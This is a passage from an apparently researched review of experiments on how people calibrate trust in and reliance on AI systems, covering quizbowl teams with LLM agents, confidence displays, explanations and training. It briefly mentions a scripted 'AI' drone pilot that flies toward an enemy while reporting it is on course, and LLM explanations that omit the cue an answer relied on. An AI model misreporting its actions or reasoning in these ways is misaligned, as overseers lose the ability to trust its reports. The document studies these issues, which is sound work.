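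Bansal and colleagues use the term "representation mismatch" for when cases that differ for the AI look the same to the person. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested could create such a mismatch, since they could identify the hospital from almost any part of an image. Radiologists might do better with a network that detects collapsed lungs from the presence of a chest drain. They can see drains, and the network's misses would follow a simple rule that they might work out after hearing about a few.

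People would have to find out about the AI's errors, though. Marvin's players got feedback after every decision, whereas a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear may find out weeks later or never. If feedback arrived for one decision in 20, a person who needed feedback on 45 decisions would have to make 900. Errors from a shortcut may also begin only when conditions change, after a long period in which people had no such errors to learn from.

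Software updates can have a similar effect. In a related experiment that Bansal and colleagues summarise, replacing an AI with a more accurate version could worsen the team's results if the new version made mistakes where the old one had been right. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published seven years after the Marvin experiments, still reports that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

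### Generalising from one answer to another

Marvin's players saw the same few features in every round, but consecutive questions to a chatbot may have little in common. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Online participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements without naming a particular model, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

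For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. To study the changes, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would alter people's beliefs. Given one pair that altered beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time.

According to this predictor, a wrong answer changes people's estimates 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour had little effect on whether people expected the AI to answer a hard chemistry question correctly, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it could. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since people who know advanced chemistry rarely get an easy question about colour wrong.

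Language models do not always fit that pattern. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football team but got an almost identically worded question wrong. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

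An example adapted from the paper shows how a more capable model can be worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

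Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of each of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right. For a user who demands 99% confidence, it scored lowest (0.379), and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392). They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

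The evidence for this reversal is weak. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% setting, and these scores are estimates from 500 pairs of questions, so the order could be due to chance. The expectations also came from BERT's predictions rather than directly from people. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. At this setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and values near 0.38 mean that people would give the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

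These results somewhat support the premise that people expect an AI to fail where a person would. But the study recorded people's beliefs rather than their reliance on the AI, and it recorded each belief after a single answer. It also did not separate questions about causes from other questions, so it cannot show whether people overestimate the AI's causal reasoning in particular.

### Experts with AI teammates

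In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a competitive team trivia game. Marvin's players and the participants who judged language models had no special expertise in their tasks. The quizbowl players formed nine teams and played 24 games in two tournaments, one in person and one online. Before playing, each team chose two AI agents as teammates from a pool. The teams knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn their strengths during play.

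The 16 agents were built on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were well behind the leading systems when the paper appeared in May 2026. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

The game required two different decisions about reliance. In the opening questions, a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and the first player or agent to buzz could answer. A wrong answer barred the whole team from the question and could lose them points. A team could mute an agent to stop it from buzzing for the rest of the game, so players had to decide whether to rely on an agent before they knew what it would say. In one game, after a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

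Teams muted agents up to 30% more on subjects that the agents did poorly on, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. This is good evidence that people can adjust their reliance to the kind of question. However, an agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether teams muted it, so they may have been reacting to mistakes more than anticipating them.

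Their timing was poor. By comparison with a player who knew in advance how each agent would do, teams muted too late in 73% of cases. In another 18% they muted too early, by an average of 9.8 questions. (The paper also states that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which is impossible if these figures are right.)

A team that won an opening question received a bonus question in three parts. For each part, the players agreed on an answer, then saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

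| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players, before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever agent was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| Players, after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7% |

The third row is a demanding comparison because nobody could pick the right agent every time without knowing the answers. The teams beat it, partly because they sometimes kept a correct answer that neither agent had given. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a correct answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first.

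Gor and colleagues report that the players missed 3.9% of opportunities for help, meaning they were wrong at first and did not adopt an agent's correct answer. The agents misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first.

These low rates cover only some of the ways reliance can go wrong. About half the time, the players had no answer or were not confident in the one they had. They then took an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. Players who had no answer and adopted a wrong one were not counted as misled. They may have had nothing better to offer, but a low rate of being misled does not show that players could recognise a wrong answer when they did not know the right one.

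About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one agent agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The players kept their wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), but they missed help in only 2.0% of the other 967 cases in which it was available. The counts are not fully reliable, because the cases behind the missed-help and misled rates add up to 1,664 in a study of 1,440 decisions, but the difference between 64.5% and 2.0% is too large to be explained by this discrepancy.

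Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias. The players might also have been counting votes, which would have been reasonable. They and one agent favoured the wrong answer, only one agent favoured the right one, and agreement was usually a good sign in this tournament. Agreement is weaker evidence when people and an AI share a misconception, but the players could not easily tell when this was happening.

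The teams seem to have become better at using the agents. When the agents disagreed, players' rate of picking the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Some of this was probably learning, but the rounds had different themes and the weaker teams did not reach the later knockout games, so the rise may overstate how much any one team learned.

### Judging an agent's plan

Someone who asks an agent to carry out a task may have to judge a plan before knowing whether it will work, whereas quiz players judge an answer that the AI has already given. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with language-model agents on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers examined what happened when users took part in the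 planning, the execution or both.

Taking part helped people fix poor plans and correct mistakes during execution, which could improve the results. But it did not make their trust match how well the agent had done. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks it made the plan worse.

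A plan contains assumptions about cause and effect, so the finding is more relevant to causal competence than a quiz result would be. A user who finds a plan plausible is accepting those assumptions. But the experiment varied how much users took part, not why plans failed, so it does not show whether causal errors are harder to spot than a wrong detail in a booking.

### Whether people and AI do better together

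If people and an AI are good at different cases, and people know when to rely on the AI, they should do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

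On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). These averages do not measure how often a combination beats both. Results varied widely between experiments, and some combinations clearly beat both.

How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this contrast across different tasks, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each.

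| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The hotel result is not evidence that people could tell when to trust it, because someone who followed the AI in a random 78% of cases and their own judgement in the rest would also have scored 69%. In the bird task, people would have scored 81% by ignoring the AI, and less by choosing at random between its answers and their own. To reach 90%, they must often have recognised when the AI was right and they were wrong.

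Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. People who are worse than the AI lose accuracy if they overrule it without good reason, while people who are better can always return to their own answer. Giving people the final decision would therefore reduce accuracy more where the AI is better, even if situational trust did not differ.

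Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap.

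The second figure also rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work by hand on samples of 30 papers at each stage, and they describe these checks as small. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest systems are probably missing.

More capable AI has not closed the gap so far, and in one respect it makes the gap harder to close, because a better AI raises the score that the human-AI team has to beat. The quiz teams did beat it, but their question writers had tried to write questions on which the strengths of people and AI would complement each other. The players also earned no points for their first answers, so they had less reason to work hard on them, and the 42.8% may understate how well they could have done alone.

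In the 2026 review, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the association. It is still plausible that dividing the work helped, since doing so in advance spares people from deciding case by case whether to rely on the AI. Whoever divides the work must make that judgement instead, but they can use test results and aren't under time pressure.

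### Varying what the AI knows about causes

The stakes in these experiments were low. Marvin's players risked 16 cents at a time, the agents' users made payments in a simulation, and the quiz players competed for prizes worth $600 in total. Exposure was also short, with tournament sessions lasting about two hours. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and found that researchers had paid little attention to how human-agent teams improve over the long term.

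An experiment that lasts an afternoon could make people look either worse or better at judging an AI than they would be at work. People might check an AI more carefully if a mistake could kill someone, but months of good performance might lead them to check it less, as happened with older automation.

More importantly for the argument about causal models, none of these experiments compared an AI that relies on causes with one that relies on a shortcut. Marvin's mistakes were arbitrary, so players could learn that it failed on small circles only by seeing it happen. Situational trust in Endsley's sense requires foresight, which a game with arbitrary rules cannot measure.

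In a direct test, experimenters could give radiologists two aids that are equally accurate at first. One relies on shadows in the lungs, and the other relies on a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves on each image. The experimenters tell half the radiologists what each aid relies on. After the radiologists have used both aids for a while, the hospital replaces the scanner, and all the radiologists hear about it.

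Radiologists who can use causal knowledge to judge the situation should stop relying on the second aid before it makes its first mistake, while continuing to rely on the first. If they use both aids less, the news has only made them more cautious. If they abandon the second aid only after it starts to fail, they are learning from its mistakes, as Marvin's players did. If only the radiologists who knew about the scanner mark respond in time, people mainly lack knowledge about the AI rather than the ability to reason about it.

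## Experiments on explanations, confidence displays and training

Few hospitals could tell their radiologists exactly what an AI relies on, because the developers often do not know. Designers have instead tried displaying the AI's confidence, showing what it is doing, having it explain its answers, and training people before they use it. These aids improve situational trust only if they help people tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, rather than just making people accept more or fewer of both. Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people about their trust or understanding, but their answers do not always predict how well they decide, as Cohen, Feng and colleagues note in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

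### Confidence that changes with the case

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and pilots have little time to respond. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network aid for detecting and handling icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence in its own performance.

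The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not help. This suggests that the display helps pilots with more than deciding whether to accept the advice. A pilot who can see that the aid's confidence is low may treat its diagnosis as provisional and watch how the aircraft responds.

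*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one, especially with a command display. The groups were small, but the result fits Endsley's preference for systems that inform people over systems that choose for them.

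### Better trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that a confidence display can improve people's trust without improving their decisions. They asked 72 online workers to judge whether people in a 1994 US census survey earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. They made their own prediction, then could keep it or switch to an AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

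Workers who did not see the AI's confidence switched about equally often whatever it was. Those who saw it switched significantly more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch less when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when workers had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Workers who saw the confidence adjusted their trust to the AI's reliability from case to case, as situational trust should, but their final answers were no more accurate.

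The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence. The question had only two possible answers, so whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right, and at every confidence level it was more often the AI. On average, the workers would have done best by always switching to the AI's answer. They were correct to be warier of the AI when its confidence was low, but their own answers were even less reliable. When its confidence was high, they seldom disagreed with it, so there were few disagreements that the confidence display could help resolve.

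Half of the workers also learned that their AI did not know anyone's marital status, the most important of the eight facts. This made no significant difference to how often they switched. They had little reason to trust this AI less overall, because it was 83% accurate in separate tests, compared with 84% for the full version. They had more reason to doubt it when a person's marital status pointed to a different answer, but an average switching rate cannot show whether they doubted it more in those cases.

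### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Zhang and colleagues had checked that their AI's confidence matched its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an AI's confidence is too high or too low. Participants looked at city photographs and said whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answers. The AI was right about 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

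In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right. In the second, another 126 people learned during practice whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and found out after each photograph whether they had been correct. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The table shows how often they adopted the AI's advice and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained from it.

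| AI's average confidence | Adoption without help | Gain without help | Adoption with help | Gain with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 | 46.1% | 8.0 |

Without help, people followed the displayed number and gained less when it was too high or too low. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the confidence they saw was about right.

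With help, about three-quarters of people recognised that their AI was overconfident or underconfident, but this did not significantly improve their results. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. They adopted its answers less often than people with the well-calibrated AI did, although both AIs were equally accurate. People who learned that their AI was underconfident should have followed it more often, but the rise in how often they did, from 40.5% to 44.9%, could easily be due to chance.

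Li and colleagues suggest that people who stopped believing the AI's confidence also stopped believing its answers. The wording of the warning may also have contributed, because its example was an AI that displays 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would have expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, less often than people were on their own (65%). The wording cannot explain the result for the underconfident AI, because that warning exaggerated the AI's underconfidence and should have encouraged people to follow the AI.

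A gain of 11.9 points would take people from about 65% to about 77%, which is better than the AI alone. The census workers did not do better than their AI alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the city AI was simulated, so its mistakes were not necessarily on the photographs that people found hard.

Li and colleagues defined good calibration by averages. An AI that reported 70% for every photograph would meet their definition but would not help anyone decide which answers to accept. Its confidence can help with that decision only if it also has resolution, meaning it is higher on the cases the AI gets right.

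### Why confidence can mislead after a shift

A confidence score estimates how often the AI would be right on similar cases under the conditions in which it was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their model on people from the same 1994 survey, and its scores were accurate for them. For example, if 80% of clerks with a certain age, education and working hours earned less than $50,000 in that survey, the model would predict a low income for such a clerk with 80% confidence.

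Given the same facts about a clerk today, the model will make the same prediction with the same confidence, but wages have risen a great deal since 1994. If only 40% of such clerks now earn less than $50,000, the model's prediction that they do will be right four times out of ten. Software that checks for unfamiliar inputs would not detect this distribution shift, because the clerk's age and hours are not unusual and the change is in how they relate to pay. Fog is easier to detect when an aid was trained in clear weather, because the images themselves look different.

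A user who knows that the model learned from 1994 incomes, and that wages have risen since then, can judge its predictions better than someone who relies only on the displayed confidence. That user will doubt the model's predictions of low income and trust its predictions of high income more than before. A general warning that the model was out of date would not have given them a reason to treat the two kinds of prediction differently.

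Users without this knowledge are in roughly the same position as the people with the overconfident city AI, which also displayed too much confidence. Most of those people did not notice. That AI was only ten points less reliable than its displayed confidence suggested. A larger gap might be easier to detect, but only if people find out which answers were wrong.

### Showing what the AI is doing

A transparent system would show its confidence, among other things. The National Academies distinguish transparency, which helps people understand what an AI is doing in real time, from explanation, which tells them why it did something, usually afterward. In fast-moving work, they expect explanations to help mainly by improving the mental model that people bring to the next situation. They report that a 2022 review of 15 studies, written by Wickens and colleagues, found significant support for transparency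 as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems.

Such a benefit could come from better monitoring, better judgements about when to accept the AI's advice, or both. A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the National Academies also describe, measured these judgements. The researchers added information in stages to a basic display of an intelligent agent's activity. Adding the agent's reasoning increased people's correct use of the agent by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding its uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by 14%. Because both rates rose, people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

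The committee warns that studies of transparency have displayed very different kinds of information, so it is hard to say what is worth showing. Some found that extra information increased people's workload, and others did not. In one study, decisions took longer when the AI displayed high confidence. Another found that displaying a system's benevolent intent improved trust and collaboration. Such a display may help a team work together, but it doesn't help people judge whether the system will be right in specific conditions, such as fog.

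### Explaining the AI and explaining the world

In the pneumonia case, an explanation tool might have reported that the model lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because the record mentioned asthma. That would have accurately described the model's computation, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. A doctor can learn a lot by comparing the report with what they know about asthma, but a reader without that knowledge might mistake the report for a medical finding.

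*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the field of explainable AI encourages this confusion. It objects that researchers treat the link between an AI's internal workings and its output like the link between a scientific explanation and a fact. It criticizes LIME, a widely used tool that estimates which features influenced a particular output, for blurring correlation and causation. It adds that explanations can mislead even about correlations, by highlighting variables that have no statistical relationship to the outcome.

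Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, likewise treat awareness of the AI's behaviour as only one part of awareness of the situation. They say explanations should cover what the AI did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a similar case. A pilot could know all of this about a landing aid without knowing that the wind has changed.

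Zhang and colleagues tested an explanation of the AI's computation in a second, much smaller experiment. Nine workers saw a bar chart of how much each of the eight facts had pushed the AI's prediction towards a high or low income. The researchers hoped that the chart would look mixed when the AI was unsure, and that this would make people cautious. But the workers switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of the AI's confidence, as did people without the chart. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The workers also knew little about incomes that they could check the chart against, unlike the doctors in the pneumonia case.

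### Agents that fail in ways people do not expect

It may be impossible to explain what an AI does if it has no consistent reasons for doing it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a programme for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The researchers had trained an agent by trial and error to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, sometimes turning away at the last moment. The researchers wanted to explain such moves by saying, for example, that it had turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have kept going.

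The agent reacted inconsistently when the researchers changed the situation in these ways. Its score collapsed even when they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, neither of which made the game harder. They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions. An explanation that credited it with avoiding enemies would have sounded reasonable but would have led people to expect a skill it did not have.

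For a later experiment with people, the team used a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which soldiers defend a base against waves of enemies. Participants could control all the soldiers or leave some to an AI helper. The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the waves. In one version, it stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After playing with the helper, participants studied replays with explanations of which conditions caused its actions.

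After the explanations, participants became better at choosing when to use the helper, and the teams performed better. Many also learned to work around its faults, for example by drawing enemies out of the bottom left corner. The researchers found no evidence that playing with the helper before the explanations led to significant improvement. Their account does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

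These causal explanations identified what caused the AI's behaviour. Having an odd number of soldiers does not in itself make a battle harder to win. It mattered only because it made this helper fail, and participants could count their soldiers before deciding whether to use the helper. An explanation in terms of pixels might have been equally accurate but would have been useless to them. Druce and colleagues therefore built a separate causal model that related the AI's actions to things a player could see.

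Some participants understood correct explanations of the helper's failures but rejected them because a human would never fail in that way. Others said that the helper was "scared of the big enemies", or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was just attacking whatever was nearest. Clear contrasts between good and bad performance helped correct these mental models. The observations are informal, but they support the premise that people expect an AI to make mistakes where someone who reasons about causes would. They also suggest that an accurate explanation may not be enough to change that expectation.

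### Explanations that distract or persuade

Reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) measured the benefits and drawbacks of explanations in the building game Minecraft, where an AI partner gathered materials while a person built a house. They tested a short phrase about what the partner had decided and a decision tree that showed the rules behind its choices. The partner followed these rules, so the explanation was accurate.

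In their first experiment, 48 people watched the game, and every two minutes the researchers hid the screen and asked them questions about it. Both explanations helped people understand the partner's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. Neither helped them perceive what was happening, perhaps because they could already see the partner's view on the screen.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the partner. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer with an explanation. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these experts already had a good enough idea of what the partner would do, so reading about it only slowed them down. Participants overall still rated the partner with the tree as more intelligent than the one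 without an explanation. A designer relying on these ratings would have chosen the tree, although it helped neither group build faster.

The partner in this game was always cooperative, so the experiment did not test whether people could tell when it was wrong. Gagan Bansal, who also led the Marvin experiments, tested this with Wu and other colleagues in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants worked on tasks from three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

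That effect can look like progress if the AI is much more accurate than the people. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study by Lai and Tan in which people detected deception with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. Explanations increased both people's accuracy and their acceptance of the AI's wrong answers. As with the fake hotel reviews, people could have become more accurate just by following the AI more often.

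### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots' written explanations look more like a person's argument than a bar chart does. Cohen and colleagues first tested them on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Some explanations were paragraphs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and others were heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced a different AI.

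People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence hardly changed. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

In a second experiment with 100 people, the researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People who saw the AI's written explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw the probability it gave each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant. A wrong answer counted as corrected only if the person chose the right answer instead.

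People could have made better use of the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to answers they had already collected. The rule accepted the AI's answer when it gave its top option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, mainly because people had rejected many correct answers that the AI was clearly confident in. The rule still needs to be tested on new answers.

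The results were very different on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Another 80 people answered ten questions each with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had again selected the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
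| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations improved decisions about both correct and wrong advice, which more trust could not have done by itself. People who read them also did better than the AI alone. The evidence about wrong advice is still limited because each group had only 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers. The improvement from 27.5% to 47.5% amounts to 16 more corrections out of 80. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrections, so one of them may be a mistake.

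Readers could probably check the explanations for the LSAT questions more easily than those for the puzzles. An LSAT question gives a short argument or set of rules in words, so readers can compare each step of the explanation with the text. To check a verbal description of a visual pattern, they have to find the pattern again in the image. If this is the reason, written explanations should help most when readers can verify the steps and least when they have to take the facts on trust.

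A reader can check an AI's argument even if it does not describe how the AI reached its answer. A language model writes its explanation as another piece of text, so it might base an answer on a misleading cue in the wording and then give an argument that leaves out the cue. Examining that argument can still help someone decide whether to accept the one answer. Predicting where the AI will fail next requires knowing about the cue, and a persuasive argument could mislead people about what the AI depends on.

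### Training people before they use an AI

Training can give people this kind of knowledge before they are under pressure. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of training in 30 teams that operated a simulated drone. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. Participants believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher in another room who followed a script, so the experimenters could control exactly how the "AI" failed.

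All the teams learned the basic tasks, and ten had no further training. Another ten had calibration training, in which they learned that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and sometimes needed repeated messages. They also saw it fail to respond promptly in a practice mission. The last ten had coordination training, in which the pilot asked for and sent essential information earlier during practice to encourage its human teammates to do the same.

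The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. In some, equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen stopped showing flight data. In others, the pilot malfunctioned. It might misinterpret its instructions or, in a simulated cyberattack, fly towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

Teams given calibration training did not overcome the pilot's failures more often than teams given basic training. But after the last mission, they agreed more strongly than the other teams that they had trusted the pilot. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training had set realistic expectations, so failures damaged trust less. A longer questionnaire about the pilot showed no significant difference. The pilot was equally unreliable for every group, so higher trust in it was not necessarily more accurate. The trust question was about the pilot in general,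 so it could not show whether people knew when to doubt it.

Coordination training had no measurable effect on how teams dealt with equipment failures, which the researchers had expected it to improve. But teams with this training overcame more of the pilot's own failures than teams with basic training, and they shared more information without being asked. A navigator who already knows the aircraft's altitude and next destination is more likely to notice that the pilot is doing something else. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately and had only ten teams per group.

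People in the calibration training learned that the pilot would fail, but not under what conditions. The StarCraft participants learned specific conditions and could look for them. This may explain why the results differed, although the tasks and the length of training were also different.

### Which aids improved discrimination

An aid can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it looks different in the two cases. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations sound plausible for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A plausible explanation then leaves the probability that the answer is right at 80%. If only half of the explanations for wrong answers sounded plausible, a plausible one would raise that probability to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.10), or 88%, and an implausible one would lower it to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or 29%.

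Mercado's displays of reasoning and uncertainty and ChatGPT-5's explanations of logic questions produced the clearest measured improvements in discrimination. In both cases, people accepted more right advice and resisted more wrong advice. The icing display probably belongs with them, since the pilots who had it stalled less and judged the aid's accuracy better. The StarCraft explanations probably do too, if the full results are as good as the summary suggests. Zhang's confidence scores helped workers distinguish more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, but the workers' decisions did not improve.

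The explanations in Bansal's 2020 experiments mainly raised acceptance of the AI's advice, while the warning about an overconfident AI mainly lowered it. Calibration training kept reported trust higher but didn't help teams deal with failures. The explanations of visual puzzles made people more confident without making them more accurate. An organisation that measured only trust would have counted some of these results as successes.

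Any of the successful methods might stop working when conditions change. The icing display depends on the AI's estimate of its own ability, and that estimate can go wrong along with its advice. The StarCraft explanations worked because the researchers had planted the faults and knew what to look for.

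## Surveys and observation of people using deployed systems

In most of the experiments, researchers knew when the AI was wrong because they had chosen the cases or planted the faults. On public roads and in military exercises, usually nobody records how reliable a system was in each situation. Researchers can ask people how much they trust the system, watch how they use it and count the accidents. But they seldom know how well the system would have performed, which they need to know to judge whether people's trust is calibrated.

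### What trust questionnaires measure

The Trust in Automation questionnaire measures general trust. Its developers started with 57 possible questions, drawing on Lee and See's review and a model of trust within organisations. They define trust as being "willing to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system", whether or not the user can monitor it or step in. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, gives the questionnaire 62% on a checklist of good practice. It lost marks partly because the final questions do not capture trust as the developers defined it. A high score might therefore come from someone who thinks a system works well but is unwilling to be vulnerable to its actions.

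Combining the answers into one score can also hide strong opinions that differ by situation. Scharowski and Perrig tested a trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The questionnaire was meant to measure a single quantity, but treating trust and distrust as separate quantities fitted the answers better. A driver who relies on a car's automation on motorways and fears it in towns could reasonably agree with statements of both trust and distrust. Their overall score would be middling, although they might have strong and accurate opinions about the automation on each kind of road.

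The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures trust in a particular situation rather than general trust. It comes from a dissertation by Holthausen (2020), *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, and a conference paper by Holthausen, Wintersberger and colleagues (2020), *Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD)*. In the first study, people watched videos of automated driving, and their scores after a near failure differed from their scores after uneventful drives. In the second, people drove two routes in a simulator, one with only automated lane keeping and one with adaptive cruise control as well. Both studies supported treating situational trust as distinct from general trust.

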